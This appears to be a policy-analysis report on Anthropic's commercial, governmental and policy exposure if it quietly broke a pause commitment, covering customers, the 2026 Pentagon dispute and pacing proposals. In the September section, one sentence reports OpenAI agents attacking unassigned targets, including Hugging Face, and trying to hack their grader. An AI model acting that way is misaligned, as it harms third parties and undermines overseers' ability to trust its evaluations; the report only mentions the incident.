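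When customers do complain, it is usually about money. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited an AI consultant who said one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". He thought some freely available models were just as good.

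Enterprise sales also depend on model quality. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz blamed a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. Customers had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Fable's data-retention terms put some buyers off. Seasonal habits may also have contributed. Mowshowitz did not list the promise Anthropic broke in February as a cause, although he had every reason to remember it. This is one blogger's explanation of one quarter, but it fits the other evidence.

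The complaint about data retention especially weakens the case that customers will enforce safety promises. Anthropic wanted to monitor a powerful model more closely to catch misuse, and some customers objected, so the commercial pressure in that case was toward fewer precautions. A pause could produce a similar conflict, since customers would have to wait longer for a better model.

### Switching is easy, but rarely all at once

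A customer who did want to punish Anthropic would often find it simple. Someone who buys Claude through a cloud marketplace can usually choose another company's model in the same place. Many large firms also use several suppliers already. When the defense department moved against Anthropic in March 2026, the weapons maker Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor", as Fortune (2026) reported. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI system that Claude is.)

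*Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language article, repeats some investors' guess that Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two tools for writing software. Nobody has confirmed this. Both tools let their users choose among models from several companies, so if the guess is right, those users could move away from Claude without either customer ending its contract. The article adds that replacing a model throughout a business would still be costly, because the business would have to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and retrain staff.

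Because customers can switch easily, Anthropic would be more likely to lose a little business gradually than a lot at once. A purchasing manager who felt uneasy about Anthropic could send the next project to Google and keep existing ones with Anthropic. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell whether the manager had done this because of trust or price.

Companies may cut their use of Claude for reasons other than lost trust. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that the two companies were trying to rely less on other firms' AI. Both develop AI themselves, and Microsoft also sells Claude. They have strong business reasons to move staff to their own products, whatever Anthropic does about pausing.

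### How customers behaved after February 2026

No well-known customer has said publicly that it left Anthropic, or demanded new terms, because the company dropped its promise to pause. In April, two months after the change, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to figures Axios cited from Ramp, a company that handles spending for businesses. The figures cover only Ramp's own clients, but they make a widespread boycott very unlikely.

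Customers reacted much more strongly to the supply-chain risk designation, the defense department's formal finding that Anthropic is a security risk as a supplier. Anthropic sued in March, and its executives described the damage in sworn statements to the court. These statements are unusually specific evidence of how business customers behave when a supplier's reputation suddenly suffers. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* gives Reuters' summary of the main claims.

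Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described several cases without naming the customers:

- A partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the US Food and Drug Administration, which removed more than $100 million of expected future revenue.
- Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million ran into trouble.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
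- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, saying that the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. The head of its public-sector business called the effect on non-government customers "real but incalculable".

Most of the money in Smith's examples was business that Anthropic hoped to win. The paused contract and the halved one come to only $20 million of agreed spending. New buyers seem more sensitive to a supplier's troubles than existing ones, which makes sense because they haven't built anything on Claude yet and lose nothing by waiting.

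Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, gave the court a much larger estimate. He said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", allowing for differences in how broadly customers might interpret the ban. Anthropic was then on course for annual revenue of almost $20 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. A loss of $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean, would be about a tenth of that revenue.

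Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge that it was suffering serious harm, so it had a reason to choose alarming examples and pessimistic forecasts. It told the public, however, that the designation left the vast majority of its customers unaffected. Sales then grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. This growth doesn't prove Rao wrong, because a judge suspended the government's measures later in March and the worst case never happened. No one can say how much Anthropic would have sold without the dispute.

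A more basic weakness of the comparison is that customers were leaving because they feared that using Claude might lose them government business or anger the administration, not because they had caught Anthropic in a lie. They would face neither risk if Anthropic broke a pause commitment, which suggests a smaller reaction. But the dispute made Anthropic look principled to many people, and a concealed breach would make it look unprincipled.

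### Whether contracts mention the Responsible Scaling Policy

A customer whose contract required Anthropic to follow its RSP could claim compensation for a breach as well as take its business elsewhere. No such clause is well known, but large customers negotiate their contracts in private, so a few of those contracts may refer to the policy, perhaps in a general statement about how Anthropic manages risk.

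Even then, the clause might give a customer little protection. A new version of the RSP can change Anthropic's commitments the day it takes effect, so the clause would have to tie the company to a particular version. The customer would also have to show that the breach caused it a loss, which would be difficult if the model worked well and no catastrophe followed. Most customers can already leave without such a clause, but its absence means that Anthropic's main commercial risk is lost sales rather than claims for damages.

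After a public breach, some customers would probably ask for new terms, as the S-1 predicts they will over the Pentagon dispute. A large bank, for instance, might want prompt notice of any departure from the RSP. Agreeing would limit Anthropic's freedom somewhat but hardly reduce its revenue.

### An estimate of the revenue at risk

The estimate below is the share of revenue Anthropic would lose over the next year if it quietly broke its commitment and the breach became widely known. It covers revenue lost because customers left, spent less or decided not to sign, and excludes fines, government bans and the consequences of any accident. The dollar amounts are based on annual revenue of $68 billion, which is revenue from July to September 2026 multiplied by four. The shares apply to all revenue, so they assume individual subscribers would react about as strongly as businesses.

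| Case | Share of revenue lost | Amount per year | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 percent | About $70 million | A few customers pause or cut their contracts and the rest carry on |
| Middle | 1.5 percent | About $1 billion | Anthropic also loses some large deals that it was still negotiating |
| High | 10 percent | About $7 billion | Customers stop believing Anthropic's other assurances, or two of the five largest leave |

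The low figure comes from comparing the $20 million of agreed spending that customers paused or cut in Smith's examples with annual revenue of almost $20 billion at the time. The quiet response to the February withdrawal supports it, and so does the fact that OpenAI and Google broke safety promises without visibly losing customers. The low figure would apply to a technical breach that Anthropic could explain, such as using a new model for research on the twelfth day of a 14-day wait.

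Adding the deals that fell through or ran into trouble brings Smith's total to about $300 million, or 1.5 percent of revenue at that pace. This is the most reasonable central guess. It could be too high, because Smith counted future business that might have arrived over several years, and the customers were under political pressure that a broken promise would not create. It could also be too low, because the examples had built up in only about two weeks, and Anthropic may have had others that it didn't describe. Anthropic would also lose 1.5 percent of its revenue if customers who supply a tenth of it moved 15 percent of their spending elsewhere. That seems plausible if the press showed that Anthropic had trained a dangerous model while claiming to be waiting.

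The high figure uses Rao's forecast and takes "multiple billions" at its smallest possible value. The customer list also gives this number, since the five largest customers supply an average of about 5 percent of revenue each. For a loss this big, breaking the commitment would have to change what buyers believed about their own data and systems. That might happen if Anthropic concealed the breach and also exposed customers to a security failure, but a broken promise about catastrophic risk that didn't affect customers themselves probably wouldn't be enough.

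Larger losses are possible, but they would need a cause other than lost trust. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. One person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* said that enforcing this would have been "a death blow". The threat was serious because the government could force even customers who trusted Anthropic completely to leave.

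## Defense and civilian government contracts

The US government, which threatened Anthropic's other customers in February 2026, was also a customer. It spends little on Claude compared with businesses, but it has powers over suppliers that no business has. Some officials want AI development to go faster, so Anthropic might not lose any government business by breaking a pause commitment.

### What the government contracts were worth

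US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government, describes how the relationship grew. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025, the defense department used Claude Gov, models made for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025, the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic to build AI into its work. OpenAI, Google and xAI got agreements with the same ceiling.

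The $200 million was a maximum, so actual spending may have been much lower. Even the full amount would be $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of annual revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic's sales averaged about $185 million a day from July to September 2026, so the whole agreement was worth slightly more than one day of sales.

Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches for $1. Anthropic was presumably hoping for paid work later.

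Anthropic's work with allied governments also looks small. It signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025 on using AI in public services, and in January 2026 Britain chose the company to help build an assistant for the GOV.UK website. The memorandum was only a statement of intent, and a pilot for one website is unlikely to bring in much money.

Indirect business is harder to measure. Defense contractors build Claude into products for the military and use it in their own work. Anthropic told Lin's court that if the government's measures took full effect, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the department. The government can therefore affect much more of Anthropic's revenue than it pays directly.

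### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools. It asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person making the decision.

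Amodei gave partly technical reasons for the limits, telling Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, that they reflected how the models behaved and failed. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

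The department did not want any supplier to set such terms. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead force it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

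Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Defense Department and some others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies, and the personnel office blocked Claude. The State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security soon cut off access too. None of these agencies had been negotiating over autonomous weapons. Within about a week, Anthropic lost customers across the government because of a dispute with one department.

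Michael gave the formal reasons in a four-page memo on March 2, after Hegseth had announced the outcome. He wrote that the department would have to run "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during operations. He also objected to the company's increasingly hostile statements in the press. Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

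### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to bring two cases.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 defense law against sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
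| Early ruling | Suspended on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Blocked | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

In the California case, government lawyers eventually accepted that Anthropic had no way to reach models already running on military systems. Lin found that this left the government with only a claim about "trust", based on Anthropic's public criticism of the department. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had not given it a chance to respond first. The law allowed Hegseth to exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures would not work, and Lin found no sign that he had considered any. The law also gave him no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The department could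 still choose another supplier.

The appeals court gave the department more latitude from the start. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if it was unsuitable.

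The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that the department had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual limits. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that under the law a company does not become a supply-chain risk by being "honest and upfront" in enforcing its restrictions.

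On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court may well agree. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. No decision had been reported by early December.

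The department began replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. In June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work by September, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. Anthropic therefore probably has little defense work left to lose. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping its products entirely, so it may lose more business from them.

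### What the dispute can tell us about a pause

Anthropic gave up government business to keep its public limits on what the government could do as a customer, and the government punished it for doing so. This is some evidence that the company will accept losing revenue to keep a commitment, but a pause would restrict Anthropic itself rather than a customer.

According to Lin's order, a Claude model does not change on its own once the military has installed it, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its contractors test before use. If Anthropic stopped training new models, the military's existing copies would work as before, but officials would have to wait for a better one.

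The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic had done to provoke the government. The appeals court blamed its refusal to agree to contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. On that view, a pause that didn't affect any contract should not provoke a similar response. But Lin thought officials were punishing public criticism. If she was right, the government could punish Anthropic for how it explained a pause, especially if Anthropic warned that the government was allowing companies to build something dangerous. Anthropic tends to explain such decisions at length, as Amodei did in his November essay.

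Michael's memo is more direct evidence about broken promises. He wrote it six days after Anthropic dropped its original pause commitment, when he needed reasons to call the company untrustworthy. None of the reasons Lin quotes from the memo mentions the commitment, although a famous promise that Anthropic had just abandoned would have been an obvious example. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "duplicity", but over its terms of service.

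Defense officials apparently did not think they had been relying on Anthropic to pause. Their silence is weaker evidence of how they would react to an unannounced breach, because Anthropic announced the change in February and they had no concealment to complain about.

### How officials might treat a breach

An administration that wanted powerful models quickly would have little reason to punish Anthropic for building one too soon. Hegseth put his order about lawful uses under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism", and in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer publicly dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI. Such officials might take a broken pause commitment as a sign that Anthropic was becoming an easier supplier, since Hegseth had wanted the company to abandon a public limit in February. But the administration does not always favor speed.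 In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Procurement rules give officials some reasons to count a breach against Anthropic. Under US law, a responsible supplier must have a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. Agencies can also debar a company, or exclude it from federal contracts for a period. The grounds include fraud, serious breaches of contract and other misconduct that casts doubt on whether the company is a responsible supplier. One rule that Lin cites also generally bars contractors from giving a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for ordinary commercial products.

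These rules were not written for voluntary safety policies. A contracting officer would normally check whether a supplier had delivered what earlier contracts required, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is not known to be a term of any government contract. A breach would matter much more if Anthropic had repeated the commitment in a bid or a written assurance to an agency while secretly breaking it. The government could then treat the repeated commitment as a false statement, and the penalties might be far worse than a lost contract.

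Officials can also distrust a supplier without any formal finding. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had discounted what the military must be able to demand from a supplier its missions depend on. Thayer was objecting to limits on lawful use, but anyone who accepts his argument should also worry about a supplier that conceals what it is doing.

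A quiet breach could hurt Anthropic in court even if officials liked the result. The department told Lin it was concerned that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. Lin found no basis for expecting such sabotage, and Henderson's dissent relied on Anthropic having been open about its restrictions. After a quiet breach, government lawyers could argue that Anthropic says one thing and does another. The argument would be weak, because training a model too early is very different from sabotaging a customer, but the breach would still be better evidence than the department had in February.

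Officials who wanted a better model would probably overlook a broken promise to pause, since they have already set aside their own formal finding against Anthropic to get one. In April, weeks after the designations, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model for cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. The National Security Agency is part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

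Allied governments might be less forgiving than the US government. Anthropic singled out the original pause commitment in its 2023 statement to the British government, so British officials could reasonably feel misled if Anthropic secretly broke a later one. Allied governments buy too little from Anthropic for this to affect its revenue much.

### How officials might treat a halt

The defense department is more likely to object to a halt if it expects to benefit from the next model. Hegseth's January memo made speed a criterion for judging suppliers and set a goal of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Delaying a model would not conflict with that goal, since the 30 days begin at release. But the department could buy the newest technology from OpenAI or Google in the meantime.

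The department now depends much less on Anthropic than it did at the start of 2026, so a halt would disrupt its work less and give officials less reason to force the company to continue. But Anthropic's replacements are already in place, which could make the work harder to win back afterward.

In the worst case, the government would try to take control. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was one version of this, and Nolan noted that Anthropic's S-1 lists possible nationalization as a political risk. Forcing a company to hand over an existing model is easier than making its researchers train one they consider too dangerous. Compelled training would be legally contentious and hard to enforce, so it seems unlikely unless officials believed a pause was letting China take the lead.

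Defense officials' reaction would also depend on why Anthropic halted. It delayed its next model in November partly to protect the weights from theft, a goal most of them would share. They would probably have less patience with a halt based on a general fear of more capable AI. The November delay is too recent to have affected any contracts, so it does not yet show how officials would respond.

### The effect on revenue

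The sums at stake are small under almost any assumption. Suppose government agencies spend $100 million a year on Claude, the annual average under the old defense ceiling, and Anthropic loses a fifth of that after a quiet breach becomes public. The loss would be $20 million, or 0.03 percent of its annual revenue. If agencies spend five times as much and Anthropic loses half of it, the loss would be $250 million, or less than 0.4 percent.

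Anthropic might even recover up to $100 million a year if a breach persuaded the administration that the company had become more cooperative and the defense department returned on the old terms. This is not very likely, because breaking a pause commitment would not settle the argument over surveillance and weapons. Under the present administration, the best single guess is that a breach would have about zero direct effect on government sales. A later administration that cared more about AI safety could buy elsewhere because of the breach.

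Anthropic would lose billions only if the government targeted its private customers again. Lin's ruling makes that harder, but the appeals ruling gives contractors a reason to be cautious. The danger comes from angering the government, and this administration would probably be angrier if Anthropic halted for a long time and publicly justified it as a response to reckless AI development than if it broke a promise to pause.

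## Influence on AI policy and on rival companies

Anthropic earns little from governments, but it wants US lawmakers to regulate its industry. It also wants rival companies to copy its safety practices and slow down alongside it. If Anthropic broke a pause commitment and lawmakers and rivals stopped listening to it, the loss would not appear in its accounts. It would still be serious, because Anthropic gives this kind of influence as a main reason for building AI.

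### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company can reduce the risk from its rivals' AI as well as its own. Other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them. Good practices attract staff, and sometimes customers and favorable press, so rivals copy the practices to compete. Anthropic's public analyses of risk also help society oversee the industry. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to order the rivals to do anything.

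The best example of Anthropic's influence on rival companies is the spread of frameworks like its first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI adopted one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when Anthropic's promise to pause was still unconditional.

Some parts of the strategy need more trust than others. A rival can test a published technique, whatever it thinks of Anthropic. But a practice wins over recruits and customers only if they believe Anthropic follows it, and a risk analysis is of little use to readers who suspect the company left something out.

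Amodei admits that although a company in the lead can do more to raise its rivals' standards, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example draws rivals into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the world gets dangerous AI sooner in exchange for precautions that won't work. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place.

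Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about how much danger would remain if every company did what Anthropic recommends. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", in which case some acceleration may be worth accepting. If Mowshowitz is right that careful work is not enough, acceleration is the larger effect.

A pause commitment is one of the few answers Anthropic has to the objection that it speeds up the AI race, because a leader that would stop when its safeguards fell behind speeds up the race less than one that would carry on. Breaking the commitment would therefore weaken the case for Anthropic's strategy as well as damage its reputation. Rivals might also copy the breach, as Williams and Freund feared they would copy the February withdrawal.

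### June: a pause if everyone else pauses

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic's research institute warned that AI might become able to design and build its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software in May. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause developing the most advanced AI.

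They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify. They argued that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who was in front, which repeats the reasoning behind the February withdrawal. Anthropic's stated expectation is a forecast rather than a promise, and it depends on verification methods that don't exist yet.

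Favaro and Clark acknowledged that companies can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Anthropic itself therefore regards quiet breaches as the main problem that any joint pause would have to solve. If Anthropic were caught in one, other companies would have good reason to refuse a deal with it until they could check its compliance for themselves.

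The reaction to Anthropic's statement was mostly doubtful. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) credited the company with urging a global pause, but a post by people at ControlAI, a group campaigning against superintelligence, argued that Anthropic had not called for one. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not think the statement was "a genuine call to slow down". The timing bothered people too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

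The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), suggested that whichever company has the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard doesn't want AI research to slow down, so he was accusing Anthropic of inconsistency. Anthropic conceded a small part of the point in November, when it announced the trial 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors.

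Anthropic also changed its position on regulation in June. In 2025 and early 2026 it had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei then argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough and that governments should regulate advanced models as they do aircraft. Outside examiners would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

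This was a large step for a company that had recently asked only for transparency, but Alex Amadori of ControlAI objected that the plan restricted the deployment of powerful AI when the world needed to restrict its development. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company before anyone applied to release it.

No leading rival publicly agreed to pause in June. The day before Anthropic published its report, OpenAI argued in its own that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*). OpenAI was therefore not responding to Anthropic, but its report shows that the two companies were emphasizing different things.

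Amodei claimed that other companies were coming round to positions Anthropic had held for years. He attributed this mainly to the risks having become "undeniable", especially after Claude Mythos Preview showed how dangerous an AI model could be to computer security. By that explanation, people changed their minds because a model frightened them, and Anthropic's good conduct had little to do with it.

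### September: quick agreement and a voluntary accord

On September 12 Amodei called openly for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination may be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

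Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting training. He also wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Anthropic made its original promise to pause that year, though only for models that became dangerous enough.

This time, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Less than seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but that evidently did not stop them from agreeing.

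But the rivals had other reasons to agree. On September 9 Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention that had begun before the chief executives spoke. Amodei cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. After that, OpenAI had its own reasons to sound cautious. Agreeing also put the rivals at almost no competitive disadvantage, since a coordinated slowdown would leave each company roughly where it stood relative to the others.

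Opinions of Anthropic mattered more to outside commentators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that people who see Amodei as the good AI executive will read the essay as responsible leadership, while those who see him as a huckster will read it as more of the same. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still wouldn't rely on him. Karpf thinks the government should handle enforcement, because the proposals all benefit Anthropic and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Trent was harsher and called existential risk the company's marketing department.

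The White House took up part of the agenda on September 29, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI attended the White House meeting. Amodei wrote that the agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. This looks like a success for Anthropic's example.

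The agreement was limited. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Those terms do little for anyone who wants to slow down. The administration also didn't have to trust Anthropic for the company to sign. Four days earlier, government lawyers had persuaded an appeals court to uphold the finding that Anthropic was a security risk.

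### October: the leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

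Part of the trouble was that the draft looked weaker than Anthropic's public proposals. In June Amodei had wanted models tested either by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorized and inspected. He had also wanted the government to be able to stop a release when the risk was unacceptable, a lower bar than an imminent catastrophe. Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Amodei had also asked in June for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, and a court hearing is one way to provide it. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had particular reason to want a judge involved.

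Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Six weeks later Amodei took a clearer position, writing in passages Mowshowitz quotes that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for harm. Amodei had publicly fought an attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, so he may have believed this all along. Still, the order of events suggests that in October the critics influenced Anthropic more than the reverse.

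Of the events of 2026, this one most resembles the exposure of a quiet breach, because outsiders could compare what Anthropic said in public with what it was doing in private. But Anthropic had not broken a promise, and it could repair some of the damage by editing a draft, which would not be possible if it had already trained a model in secret.

### November: "not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public attack on the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

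Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists three of the organizers' complaints: that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, that it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the target as the gap between the company's public image and its conduct.

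The February withdrawal was announced openly, so it is unfair to say it was done "quietly", though the word is understandable because the announcement never mentioned pausing. Nine months later, critics were treating the withdrawal as evidence of stealth. Announcing a change clearly may spare a company some anger at the time, but that protection doesn't seem to last.

The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. By November 24 there were more than 1,000, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Max Tegmark also signed, and the nonprofit he chairs, the Future of Life Institute, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the same day.

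It's harder to say how much trust Anthropic had lost. Some signatories had never much trusted any AI company, and others compete with Anthropic or want AI to develop faster. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for accelerating technology, presumably wasn't upset that Anthropic had become less willing to pause. Signatories as different as Verdon and Nate Soares, who runs a research institute known for its warnings about extinction, show that Anthropic has many kinds of opponents, but not that the broken promise created them.

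The defection of former allies is better evidence. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. They had been among Anthropic's closest supporters, and lawmakers who want a second opinion on its proposals are likely to ask people like them. Investors were less troubled, and the share sale raised more than $81 billion, making it the largest initial public offering in history.

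On November 30, in the essay announcing the delay of Anthropic's next model, Amodei proposed five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two go well beyond his June plan, which focused on the release of finished models. They also bring Anthropic closer to what Amadori and the protesters had asked for, though the speed limit falls short of a ban.

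It is too early to know whether lawmakers will adopt Amodei's proposals, but the first responses show that people can distrust a company and still agree with it. Mowshowitz, one of the harshest critics in February, strongly agreed with Amodei's proposals on state laws and lawsuits, which he could judge from the text alone.

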